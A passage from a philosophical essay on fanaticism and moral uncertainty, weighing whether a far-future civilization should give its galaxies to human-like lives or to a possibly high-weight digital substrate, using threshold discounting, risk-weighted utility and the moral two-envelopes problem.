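Trimming the top 1 in 10,000 of the distribution, which is Buffon's threshold, removes about four-fifths of the average in the narrower distribution and more than 99.9% of it in the wider one. But if the median is 0.01, the expected weight is still 76 in the narrower distribution and about 160,000 in the wider one, and every galaxy goes to the substrate. The average stays high because even the narrower distribution keeps all weights up to 27 million times the median. Quantile discounting, which replaces the trimmed weights with the value at the cut-off, gives higher averages of about 100 and 310,000 for the same median.

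The civilization would allocate the galaxies to human-like lives only if it trimmed about the top 4% of the narrower distribution or the top 13% of the wider one, and few people would call a 13% chance negligible.

### Dominated choices and cycles

Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 would also be indifferent between a 1 in 10,000 chance of a galaxy full of happy people and no chance of one, even though the first option might turn out better and cannot turn out worse. The usual fix for this problem is to use the ignored probabilities to break ties.

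Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the threshold is 3%. Ticket A has a 50% chance of paying $10, a 1% chance of paying $100, and otherwise pays nothing. Ticket B is identical except that in one state, which has a probability of 1%, it pays $100 instead of $10. The discounter ignores the $100 prizes on both tickets and scales up the other probabilities. Ticket A is then worth $5.05 and ticket B $5.00, so she prefers A, although B pays at least as much in every state. B's extra 1% chance of $100 lowers its value because she ignores that chance, and scaling up shifts part of its probability to the result in which B pays nothing.

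Ignoring unlikely states avoids the problem in this example, but it can produce cycles. In another of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is 2% and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B pays $10 on every number. Option C pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 on every other number.

1. A is better than B, because its 2% chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold and is worth $20.
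2. B is better than C, because C's $1,000 has only a 1% chance and does not count, which leaves $10 against $1.
3. C is better than A. Both pay $1,000 on number 1, but only A does so on number 2, so these are separate states with a 1% chance each. The discounter ignores both, which leaves $1 against nothing.

Comparing all three options at once removes the cycle and makes B the best. But if C is withdrawn, A becomes better than B. A civilization that reasons this way could move every galaxy from one use to another because a third plan, which it never meant to adopt, became unavailable.

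Discounting by tails or quantiles handles both of these examples correctly, and such theories can respect stochastic dominance if they apply to final outcomes.

### Paying to keep a bad gamble

Theories that discount tails or quantiles violate Independence. This principle requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives some chance of A and otherwise C is better than one that gives the same chance of B and otherwise C. Mixing a gamble with something else can push any of its probabilities below the threshold, so the discounter may value the mixture very differently from its parts.

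Kosonen builds a money pump from this. Let the threshold be 2%, and let B be an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1 million. Everyone, including the discounter, would rather have nothing than B. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her B with a probability of 2% and $1 otherwise. Her chance of losing $1 million is 1%, so she ignores it and values the ticket at 99 cents. She would value a ticket that gave her nothing in place of B at 98 cents.

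If the 2% event occurs, a dealer will let her give up B for free. She knows that she would accept, so her ticket is in effect the one worth 98 cents. The dealer therefore offers to cancel the swap in advance for half a cent. She pays, and ends up with a 2% chance of B, with its even chance of losing $1 million, and $1 otherwise. She could have had the same ticket for free by declining both offers.

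The discounter could avoid paying by resolving in advance to refuse the swap and sticking to that plan. Kosonen thinks this is untenable because it means choosing an even chance of losing $1 million over a guarantee of losing nothing. The loss could also be as large as we like. Alternatively, she could measure gains and losses from what she already holds, and then she won't pay if she starts with the ticket. But the problem returns if someone offers her the ticket for the first time.

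A civilization that allocates the universe only once might never meet such a dealer. The preference that makes the pump possible is still worrying, because a civilization that ignores small probabilities would disregard an unlikely loss however large it is. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would run the digital workers for an improvement of about 1%, despite a 1 in 10,000 chance of extreme suffering, even if that suffering had a weight of a trillion.

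Expected-value maximizers have a similar weakness, since they will accept an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Kosonen thinks the discounter's position is worse, because the discounter pays money in the Independence pump and gets nothing in return.

### Chances that add up

Small chances can add up to large ones over a sequence of choices, and Yoaav Isaacs raised this as a problem for discounting small probabilities. Smith and Monton replied that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

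Suppose 10,000 planners each control one region of the universe and have a different substrate design. Exactly one design has a moral weight of 1,000,000, the others have a weight of 0.01, and nobody knows which is which. If the planners ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000, each disregards her 1 in 10,000 chance of having the valuable design and chooses human-like lives, which have a weight of 1. The average weight across the universe is then 1. If they had all built their designs, it would certainly have been about 100. Kosonen describes the same problem with many defense systems that each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If every operator ignores her own chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits.

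Judging the planners' choices together solves the problem, but then what one planner ought to do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and she cannot affect them.

Pruss proposes trimming the results of whole policies instead of single decisions. His example is someone who lives forever and is regularly offered the same small chance of a gigantic benefit. If she turns it down every time, she almost surely misses an infinite amount of value, but a policy of accepting has a high chance of success, so trimming doesn't remove its benefits. This makes no difference in the one-in-ten-thousand case, because the same substrate succeeds either everywhere or nowhere.

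Discounters must also reject the argument from what is good for each possible mind. Kosonen imagines someone at a celebration who fires a gun into the air. Everyone enjoys the shot, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will almost certainly hit someone. A discounter who judged the shot by each person's prospects would approve of it, so she has to consider the crowd as a whole. For the same reason, she can prefer the varied plan, which is certain to succeed in one region, to the uniform plan, which will probably fail in all of them.

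### Small changes to large probabilities

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a choice between a sure thing and a tiny chance is a special case. A vote, for example, usually adds very slightly to a candidate's already fair chance of winning, and rarely gives a hopeless candidate a tiny chance.

Suppose a civilization has a 50% chance of a universe with a weight of 1,000,000 per unit of resource, and otherwise gets a weight of 0.01. It can either add a sure 1 to the value per unit, as much as an extra universe of human-like lives would add, or raise the chance of the higher weight from 50% to 50.01%. Cutting the top and bottom thousandth of the possibilities barely affects this choice, because the extra chance falls in the middle of the distribution. A civilization that trims tails therefore gives up the sure gain for the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of a millionfold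 weight that it refused when that chance was offered alone.

Discounters could apply their rule to the changes an act makes instead of to the final outcomes. The civilization would then ignore the extra chance, as it presumably wanted to. But Kosonen notes that a rule based only on changes from a baseline must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

Tarsney shows that no theory can do everything critics of long shots want. Suppose someone will always accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of any loss, however great, in exchange for a sure gain of one galaxy. A lottery will pick a number from 1 to 1,000 at random, and she will get two million galaxies whatever the number is. She accepts a trade that adds one galaxy whatever the number is but takes away a million if it is 1. She then accepts the same trade for number 2, and so on up to 1,000. Whichever number is picked, she has now gained 1,000 galaxies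 and lost a million, so she is certain to have 999,000 fewer than she started with.

She must either prefer this result to her starting position or have circular preferences. Tarsney credits Pietro Cibinel with a related argument that discounting can avoid fanaticism only by allowing such cycles. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow gaps in a person's preferences, so that she might prefer neither the sure good nor the long shot, instead of insisting on the opposite view. If a civilization had such a gap in the one-in-ten-thousand case, its preferences would not settle how to use its galaxies.

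### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility reduces the influence of small probabilities without using a threshold. We start with the value of the worst possible result, then add the gain from each result to the next better one, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better result, and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a one-in-ten chance of an improvement counts as one in a hundred.

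For the substrate, with a credence p in a high weight W, the risk-weighted value per unit of resource is

0.01 + r(p) × (W − 0.01).

With r(p) = p², this is 0.02 in the one-in-ten-thousand case and about 10 in the one-in-ten case. All the galaxies therefore go to human-like lives in the first case and to the substrate in the second, as many people would want. The total is still a straight line in the share of galaxies, so the galaxies are not split between the two uses.

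Under r(p) = p², a gamble is worth the expected value of the worse of two independent attempts at it. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, both attempts succeed once in 100 million times, so the civilization will convert everything only if the substrate's weight is at least about 100 million. This attitude is still fanatical, because a high enough weight makes up for any probability, however small, but the weight must rise a hundredfold each time the probability falls tenfold.

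Extreme weights therefore dominate only if credence falls much more slowly as weight rises. If credence falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in weight (a = 1 in the power law), the expected weight is infinite but the risk-weighted value is only 2. The risk-weighted value becomes infinite when a is 1/2 or less. For a lognormal with a standard deviation of two factors of ten, it is about 45 times the median. With a median of 0.01, that is 0.45, so the galaxies go to human-like lives. None of the thresholds in the table produces this verdict. With a standard deviation of three factors of ten, the risk-weighted value is about 24,000 times the median, and the galaxies go to the substrate.

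The verdicts depend on how strongly the person dislikes risk. If r(p) is p raised to a power below about 1.5, the resources go to the substrate in both cases, and if the power is above about 3, they go to human-like lives in both. Buchak thinks that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk, so the theory doesn't determine which power a civilization should use.

Unlike expected value, the theory favors spreading resources across designs. If a civilization divides the universe among 10,000 designs, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of a weight of 1,000,000, the risk-weighted value is about 48, compared with 0.02 for a single design. The civilization would then give every galaxy to the designs as a group, though it would refuse to give one galaxy to any single design considered alone.

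The theory also makes a person more careful about small chances of disaster, whereas a threshold makes her ignore them. With r(p) = p², a small chance of the worst result gets about twice its usual weight. Running the digital workers would then have a risk-weighted value of −0.99, so the civilization would rather leave the universe empty.

Risk-weighted expected utility avoids the jump at the threshold, and it ranks options the same way when a hypothesis is split into pieces. It also never prefers a stochastically dominated option. But it violates Independence, so its supporters face money pumps too, and they reply in much the same way as discounters.

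### Wanting to make a difference

Some people worry more about achieving nothing themselves than about how the universe might turn out. A donor might choose a charity that will certainly help ten people over one with a small chance of helping a million because she doesn't want her money to go to waste. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have examined this attitude, which combines a desire to make a difference with an aversion to risk.

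We can apply Buchak's formula, with r(p) = p², to the difference an act makes instead of to the final value. The answer then depends on what would happen if the civilization did nothing. Take the one-in-ten-thousand case, and suppose the universe will fill with human-like lives by default. Switching to the substrate has a risk-weighted difference of −0.98, so the civilization does not switch. Now suppose the universe will fill with the substrate by default. Switching to human-like lives will almost certainly improve matters by 0.99 per unit, but there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 999,999 per unit. The risk-weighted difference is about −199, so the civilization again does not switch.

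Whichever use of the universe is the starting point keeps all 20 billion galaxies, even though the possible outcomes are the same in both situations. In the one-in-ten case, the substrate is chosen from either starting point.

Greaves and her colleagues object that this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to be better, because it can lead someone to choose a stochastically dominated option. Suppose that two theories of consciousness are equally likely, and a region will by default hold a substrate worth 10 if the first is true and 0 if the second is. A planner can improve the substrate so that it is worth 1 more on either theory, or replace it with one worth 2 on the first theory and 12 on the second. Replacement gives even chances of 12 and 2, while improvement gives even chances of 11 and 1, so replacement offers a better distribution of results. But the improvement certainly makes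 a difference of 1, while the replacement makes a difference of −8 or 12, which has a risk-weighted value of −3, so a planner who is risk-averse about the difference she makes chooses the improvement.

They also argue that a group of people who give small probabilities less weight can defeat its own aims. For example, each of the 10,000 planners with different designs has a 99.99% chance of achieving almost nothing with her design, so each chooses human-like lives instead. Together they give up a guaranteed hundredfold gain.

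Tarsney suggests that people describe choices like voting in terms of very small probabilities because they focus on the difference they make, and that they ought to care instead about how well things turn out. Someone defending that focus might say that a donor may reasonably want her own life's work to achieve something. That reason is weaker for a civilization deciding how to use every galaxy it can reach, because the people who will live there gain nothing from the planners' sense of having made a difference.

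## Whether weights can be compared across moral theories

A planner who cares only about how well the universe turns out still needs a unit to measure that. We used human-like lives, with a weight of 1 per unit of resource, and the substrate's expected weight then came to about 100 in both cases. Some critics think this number is an artefact of the choice of unit.

Suppose the planner instead sets the substrate's weight at 1 and keeps the same credences. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, she is 99.99% sure that the substrate matters a hundredth as much as human-like lives, which gives those lives a weight of 100. She has a 0.01% credence that their weight is one millionth. Their expected weight is 99.99, so every galaxy should go to them.

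| | Substrate's expected weight, with human-like lives set at 1 | Expected weight of human-like lives, with the substrate set at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten-thousand case | 100 | 100 |
| One-in-ten case | 100 | 90 |

If a human-like life is assigned a value of 1, nearly all of the total comes from the possibility that the substrate is extremely valuable. If the substrate is assigned a value of 1 instead, nearly all of the total comes from the possibility that the substrate is almost worthless, because dividing by a small number gives a large one. Michael St. Jules points out in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) that the average of an uncertain ratio multiplied by the average of its reciprocal is always more than 1.

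Wider uncertainty strengthens both conclusions. If the substrate's weight follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.01 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, measuring in human units favors the substrate by about 400 to 1, and measuring in substrate units favors human-like lives by about 4 million to 1.

### Two envelopes and two elephants

In the classic version of this puzzle, which is simpler than the one Chalmers discussed, one envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold x/2 or 2x, an average of 1.25x. So it seems you should swap, and by the same reasoning you should then swap back. But if the amounts are $10 and $20, you lose $10 by swapping when x is $20 and gain $10 when x is $10, so swapping gains nothing on average. The calculation goes wrong because it treats x as a fixed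 amount, when it stands for a different sum in each possibility.

Brian Tomasik described a moral version of the two envelopes problem on his site Reducing Suffering. You can press a button that spares one human some pain or a button that spares two elephants, but not both. You give equal credence to two views. On one, every animal counts equally, so helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. On the other, animals count in proportion to their neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human (a simplified version of an old estimate), so helping the elephants is half as good. Helping the elephants has an expected value of 1.25 if helping the human is the unit, but helping the human has an expected value of 1.25 if helping the elephants is the unit.

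Tomasik thinks we can solve the puzzle if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose you have a single measure of value, such as the rate at which neurons fire in certain pleasure centers. You know that a human scores 1, and you think two elephants together are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, which is higher than the human's, so you favor the elephants and have no reason to switch back.

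He thinks moral uncertainty is different, because each moral view has its own scale. Multiplying every number in a view by 1,000 doesn't change what it recommends. But if we multiply the neuron-counting view by 1,000 before averaging, the human scores 500.5 and the elephants 251. Nothing in either view determines whether we should multiply.

We can put the two cases in the same form. Suppose there is a high-weight theory, with credence p, on which the substrate is worth W times as much as human-like lives, and a low-weight theory on which it is worth a hundredth as much. Let h be how much a human-like life matters on the high-weight theory, compared with how much it matters on the low-weight theory. The substrate has the higher expected value if

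h > 0.99(1 − p) / [p(W − 1)].

This is about 1/101 in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 1/112 in the one-in-ten case. Using human-like lives as the unit sets h at 1, while using the substrate as the unit sets h at one in 100 million in the one-in-ten-thousand case and one in 100,000 in the one-in-ten case. The allocation of 20 billion galaxies therefore depends on h, which neither theory specifies.

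### Three ways for a comparison to go wrong

Derek Shiller worked on a project at the research organization Rethink Priorities that estimated the moral weights of farmed animals. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, separates three difficulties within the puzzle.

He calls one the pinning problem. We can name an unknown quantity, such as the x dollars in the envelope, and then use it as a unit without noticing that the name refers to different amounts in different possibilities.

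Another is the ratio incorporation problem. Suppose you learn that a donation to one charity does ten times as much good as a donation to another, when you had thought it did five times as much. You could raise your estimate of the first charity, lower your estimate of the second, or do some of both. Now suppose you know only that the ratio is 10 to 1 or 1 to 2, with equal chances. If you keep your estimate of the first charity at 10, the second is worth 1 or 20, an average of 10.5, and looks slightly better. If you keep your estimate of the second at 1, the first is worth 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25, and looks far better. Someone who learned that the substrate was worth a million times as much as a human life could likewise raise her estimate of the substrate or lower her estimate of human lives.

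The metric locality problem is the most serious, because it may rule out any solution to the others. Two theories may measure such different things that nothing converts one scale to the other, just as no number of euros equals 80 degrees Fahrenheit. We can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius because both measure temperature, and we need only one shared point and the relative size of the degrees. Shiller thinks moral theories can plausibly share a zero, the value of there being no subject at all, and that we then need one more fixed point to convert between them.

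### Human experience as the unit

Shiller and St. Jules both take the value of human experience as the other fixed point, because we know it directly. A pricked finger hurts just as much whatever we learn about neurons and suffering. St. Jules compares this with learning that water is H₂O, which didn't make water any more or less important to human life. If we discovered that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, we wouldn't decide that our pain mattered less. We are uncertain how far other minds have what we have, so the uncertainty belongs in their weights, and ours should stay at 1.

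St. Jules adds a reason not to use other minds as the unit. A chicken might feel nothing, in which case the ratio of human to chicken value involves dividing by zero. Likewise, given any nonzero credence that the substrate has no experience, the expected weight of human-like lives in substrate units is infinite or undefined.

On this view h is 1, and the substrate's expected weight is about 100 in both cases. The reply preserves both the arithmetic and the conclusion that most people wanted to avoid.

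Critics object that other minds could make the same argument. Commenting on Shiller's post, titotal imagines two friends from Earth who meet two aliens in space. An accident leaves one human and one alien drifting away, and the other two can rescue only one of them. Suppose value depends on the number of neurons, and the remaining human thinks there is a 50% chance that the alien has as many as she does, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected number of neurons is about three times hers, so she should save the alien. The remaining alien reasons the same way and wants to save the human. Similarly, a human civilization and a civilization of digital minds with this uncertainty about each other would each give its galaxies to the other's kind of mind.

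Shiller accepts that this is odd but doesn't think it is a mistake, since each side knows what its own experience is like and lacks the other's evidence. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, turns the oddity into a money pump. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain should be indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so she would agree to help the human if paid a penny. Once she has experiences again and uses them as her unit, she will pay two pennies to switch to the alien, whatever those experiences are like, so she is certain to end up a penny poorer.

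St. Jules replies that nobody starts from that position, because we formed our concept of welfare from our own experiences. Shiller replies that the money pump works only on someone with strange beliefs. Suppose human experience could be worth at most N. The alien's experience can be equally likely to be worth half or twice as much, whatever the human's turns out to be worth, only if it could be worth 2N. Someone who believed that should have favored the alien from the start. She could avoid this by giving every particular value a probability of zero, but that leads to predictable losses for other reasons.

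Finnveden answers that this solution requires a prior over how good experience could be. Anyone who adopts the solution should ask whether her own experience was better or worse than she would have expected before having any, and should give other minds less weight if it was better. He has never seen anyone attempt this and doubts that it makes sense. The need for a prior is harder to avoid for the substrate than for chickens, because we know so little about the substrate that any estimate of its weight would depend mostly on the prior.

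Shiller warns against extending his project's method to non-biological systems. The method infers welfare from proxies such as brain size and aversive behavior, which are better evidence about animals that share our evolutionary history and anatomy. St. Jules extends the human unit to aliens and artificial systems. The two positions are compatible because Shiller's concerns the evidence for a weight and St. Jules's concerns the unit used to state it. If both are right, we can give the substrate a weight on the human scale but have almost no evidence for any particular number.

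Human experience also contains more than one possible unit. St. Jules supposes that we are unsure whether an unpleasant feeling matters twice as much as a frustrated preference or half as much. Whichever we fix at 1, the other has an expected value of 1.25, so the puzzle arises even within a single human life. He suggests doing the calculation separately for each unit and then settling the disagreement by a method that doesn't compare them. For the substrate, the choice of unit could decide everything. A mind with nothing but pleasure may count for a great deal if we fix the value of human pleasure, but for very little if we fix the value of a human friendship.

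### Facts about minds or judgments about value

The human unit is most convincing where the uncertainty is factual. The uncertainty about super-beneficiaries is mainly factual, because whether computer hardware can support experience, and how intense that experience would be, look like questions of fact. But whether bliss matters much in a being without memory or plans looks like a moral question. The uncertainty about super-patients is mainly moral, because whether a mind could have superhuman moral status also looks like a moral question.

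Tomasik would treat much more of the question as moral. In *Is brain size morally relevant*, he argues that we choose how to measure the "amount of conscious emotion" in a mind according to which features we find morally compelling. On that view, a complete physical description of the substrate would not settle its moral weight. Shiller thinks this view is more plausible for insects than for chickens, which probably share the kind of state that underlies our own consciousness. The substrate differs from us at least as much as an insect does, so Tomasik's view is hard to dismiss in its case.

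The best allocation can depend on how we divide our uncertainty between the facts about experience and the moral theories. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the substrate holds 100 times as much experience per unit of resource as human-like lives, and we have a 1-in-10 credence in a moral theory on which such experience counts 10,000 times as much as ours. Our combined credence in a weight of 1,000,000 is then 1 in 10,000. On the more likely theory, which counts all experience equally, the substrate's expected weight is only 0.11. If the chance of rich experience were instead 1 in 10 and the credence in the multiplier 1 in 1,000, the combined credence would be the same. But the substrate's expected weight on the more likely theory would be about 10. A planner who follows that theory would give every galaxy to human-like lives in the first case and to the substrate in the second.

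### Adding up across theories

The most prominent rule for choosing under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which works like maximizing expected value. Each theory gives every option a degree of choiceworthiness, a number for how strong the moral reasons to choose it are. We multiply each number by our credence in the theory, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who developed the rule most fully, suggest that many theories share a universal scale, which would settle the value of h.

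Shiller offers a more modest way to build a common scale. Under hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain have value. Suppose that under a second theory, hedonism+, these have value for exactly the same reasons, but autonomy also has value. We can then assume that pleasure matters equally on both theories and work out the value of autonomy from how much pleasure is worth giving up for it under hedonism+.

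He notes that this may put more at stake on theories that value more things, which can work against the substrate. Suppose the substrate certainly yields 1,000 times as much pleasure per unit of resource as human-like lives. Suppose we also have a 1-in-100,000 credence in a theory on which the friendship and knowledge in human-like lives are worth 200 million times as much as the pleasure in them. The expected weight of human-like lives is then about 2,001, compared with 1,000 for the substrate, so every galaxy goes back to human-like lives. A tiny credence in very high moral weight still determines the whole allocation, but now in our favor.

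*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room holds a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of holding four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which rates saving the collapsed person at −2 and trying to save the four at −1. It has a credence of 0.01 in a duty-based theory, which rates the same choices at −1,000 and −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are about −12 and −101, so the robot goes to the collapsed person, although the utilitarian theory favors the other room.

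They call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and options, we can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking by themselves. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every k above zero. In the proof, a new theory controls the ranking once the smallest difference it assigns between any two options is large enough. The theorem assumes that all the theories share a scale, so someone who agrees with Tomasik can accept it and still deny that there is any total to maximize.

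Their main alternatives are based on methods from statistics. The trimmed mean ignores the theories that rate an option highest and lowest, up to a total credence of k at each end, and adds up the rest. If k is 1 in 100, it gives every galaxy to human-like lives in the one-in-ten-thousand case and to the substrate in the one-in-ten case. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is fanatical for any credence above k, but not for credences up to k.

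The rule drops only whole theories, so its results depend on how finely we divide them. In the one-in-ten case with a k of 1 in 20, the high-weight theory is too probable to drop, and the substrate's expected weight stays at about 100. If we replace that theory with ten slightly different versions, each with a credence of 1 in 100, the rule drops five of them, which halves the expected weight.

The other alternative is to choose the option with the highest median rating. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule isn't fanatical for any k below one-half. In both cases it gives every galaxy to human-like lives, whichever kind of mind we use as the unit, because the low-weight theory has most of the credence and so its ratings are the medians. But a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the others. Under this rule, someone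 51% sure that the substrate is slightly worse than human-like lives, and 49% sure that it is a million times better, would leave it unbuilt. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may be a serious drawback, and they tentatively favor moderate trimming.

### Giving every theory the same range

Normalization keeps the adding up but rescales the theories first. Range normalization stretches or shrinks each theory until its best and worst options are the same distance apart. In our cases, suppose the options are the possible divisions of the galaxies between the two uses. On the high-weight theory, the best division gives everything to the substrate and the worst gives it nothing. On the low-weight theory, the order is reversed. If we give both theories a range of 1, and the substrate gets a share x of the galaxies, the total is

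px + (1 − p)(1 − x).

The formula no longer contains W, so even a weight of 10³⁰ would make no difference. The total is highest at x = 0 whenever p is below one-half, so every galaxy goes to human-like lives in both cases.

Variance normalization rescales the theories so that their ratings have the same variance across the options. It gives the same verdict for the options considered here because both theories are linear in x. The next table compares the values of h that these methods imply with the value at which the planner would be indifferent.

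| | h in the one-in-ten-thousand case | h in the one-in-ten case | Every galaxy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like lives as the unit | 1 | 1 | the substrate |
| Indifference point | 1/101 | 1/112 | either |
| Equal ranges | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | human-like lives |
| Substrate as the unit | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | human-like lives |

The result is fragile because the ranges being equalized depend on which options we include. Suppose the civilization could also fill the universe with misery, and both theories agree that this would be as bad as the high-weight theory says the substrate is good. Nobody would choose this option, but including it enormously stretches the low-weight theory's range and only doubles the high-weight theory's. As a result, h rises to about one-half, and every galaxy goes to the substrate in both cases.

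Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related objection to methods that fix each theory's scale by its best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. This discovery raises the value of the best feasible future on a theory that sets no upper limit on value. Keeping the range the same would cut that theory's influence on unchanged choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is absurd.

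*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) argues that the aim of normalization, giving equal influence to theories held with equal credence, is itself the problem. Suppose someone is evenly split between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more on the poor than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalization removes this difference in stakes. So maximizing expected choiceworthiness either lets high-stakes theories dominate at tiny credences or ignores differences in stakes that ought to matter, and Baker doubts that any version of the rule can avoid both problems.

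### A safe option and an ambitious one

The choice of method also matters in cases that don't involve substrates. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options, splitting their credence evenly among three utilitarian views. Value has no limits on the first view, both a ceiling and a floor on the second, and only a ceiling on the third.

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
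|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Common-sense utopia achieves a ten-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future on the unlimited view, and 80% of it on the two views with a ceiling. The worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good on the unlimited view and on the view with both a ceiling and a floor. On the view with a ceiling but no floor, it is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

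If we set the gap between extinction and the best feasible future at 1 on all three views, the safe option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −330. The ambitious option is then far worse than extinction because the view without a floor gives so much weight to a 10% chance of dystopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view without a floor treat suffering the same way, so it is natural to treat them as agreeing on how bad the worst feasible future is. The two views with a ceiling seem to agree on how good the best feasible future is. On this scale, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on the others. With the same illustrative values, the safe option scores about 170 and the ambitious one about 1,700. Under variance normalization, the safe option scores slightly higher than the ambitious one.

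They draw no firm conclusion about which option is better. But they conclude that on the most plausible methods, pairwise comparison and variance normalization, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unlimited view than on the others. The unlimited view therefore tends to determine the decision when every option is better than extinction.

Even if a person believes that value has a ceiling, a small credence in the linear view may determine which allocation has the higher expected value for her. Suppose her ceiling follows the formula v/(v + K) with K = 1, and that it agrees with the linear view about the value of very small amounts of good. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, converting every galaxy to the substrate then has a higher expected value than converting none once her credence in the linear view passes about 1 in 200. In the one-in-ten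 case, the threshold is about 1 in 250.

### A small credence in fanaticism

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that this happens quite generally, so that anyone with some credence in fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic. The blogger asks us to compare three prizes:

- **A** pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- **B** pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
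- **C** gives a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

If bounded and unbounded value are equally likely, B seems better than A, since it offers far more value with the same probability. C seems better than B, because both have value only if value is unbounded, in which case any chance of infinite value is better than a finite amount. By transitivity, C is better than A. He uses similar steps against theories that ignore small probabilities, and argues that the conclusion holds even for someone with only a 1-in-10-billion credence in fanaticism.

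A finite version is enough for the one-in-ten-thousand case. Suppose a planner is 98% sure that she should ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and 2% sure that she should maximize expected value. She puts both theories on the human scale. The substrate is worth 0.01 on the first theory and 100 on the second, so its average value, weighted by her credences, is about 2, and she converts the universe into it.

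Michael O'Connor, replying to the post, objects that the argument assumes a common scale across theories. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he needs only judgments about which of two prizes is better. For example, he judges that creating 10 trillion people if value is unbounded is better than creating 10,000 if it is bounded. But that is still a comparison across theories. Under range normalization, A would be better than B if 50,000 units were half of all possible value on the bounded theory and 10 billion were a negligible share on the unbounded one. Bentham's Bulldog would find that ranking very hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection to range methods gives him some support. He concedes that his argument probably doesn't work between consequentialism and duty-based theories, because they measure different things.

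The step from B to C has a different weakness. It is sound for someone who already accepts that any chance of infinite value is better than a finite good. But a planner who ignores tiny probabilities in all her choices, including those under moral uncertainty, would ignore the 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance whatever she thought about value, and would prefer B. So the argument works only if the rule for combining theories is itself sensitive to tiny chances of enormous stakes.

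Baker examines a rule that converts choiceworthiness into a utility with a ceiling of 100 and then maximizes expected utility. Suppose a moderate theory, with a credence of 0.99999, rates two acts at 10 and 5, while a fanatical theory with the remaining credence rates them at 5 and 1,000,000. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the second act by about 15 to 10, but Baker's rule favors the first by about 10 to 5.

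Baker then asks what to do if we are unsure whether to use the ceiling. If we averaged the two rules, the one without a ceiling would take over again as the fanatical theory's stakes rose. We could stop the regress by holding that there is a correct rule for choosing under uncertainty and that we ought to follow it even if we doubt it. Doubts about fanaticism would then not affect what we ought to do. Baker leaves this position for others to develop, and it does not help someone who wants to know which rule is correct.

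A planner also can't discard the high-stakes theories as false. Baker notes that for any theory, there is another that ranks every option the same way and differs only in holding that everything matters a million times as much. The usual ways of testing moral theories can't distinguish the two, so on a universal scale we might have some credence in every such amplification. If that credence falls less than tenfold for each tenfold rise in the stakes, the expected stakes are infinite, as they were for moral weights.

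A fanatic wouldn't immediately settle on the substrate either, because they would keep looking for theories with higher stakes. Baker thinks they would move from philosophy to comparative religion in that search.

### Rules that never add up the stakes

Some rules for moral uncertainty don't need a common scale, such as acting on the theory with the highest credence. In both cases that is the low-weight theory, so human-like lives get every galaxy, whatever the value of W. But the result depends on how finely we divide the theories. In the one-in-ten case, we could split the 90% credence in the low-weight theory among ten versions that give the substrate slightly different weights (0.010, 0.011 and so on). Each would have a credence of 9%, so we would allocate every galaxy by the high-weight theory, which has 10%.

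Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain over what to do. If the delegates divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the substrate gets 2 million in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 2 billion in the one-in-ten case. Neither raising W from a million to a trillion nor merging or splitting similar theories would change those shares. If the delegates voted by simple majority instead, human-like lives would get everything.

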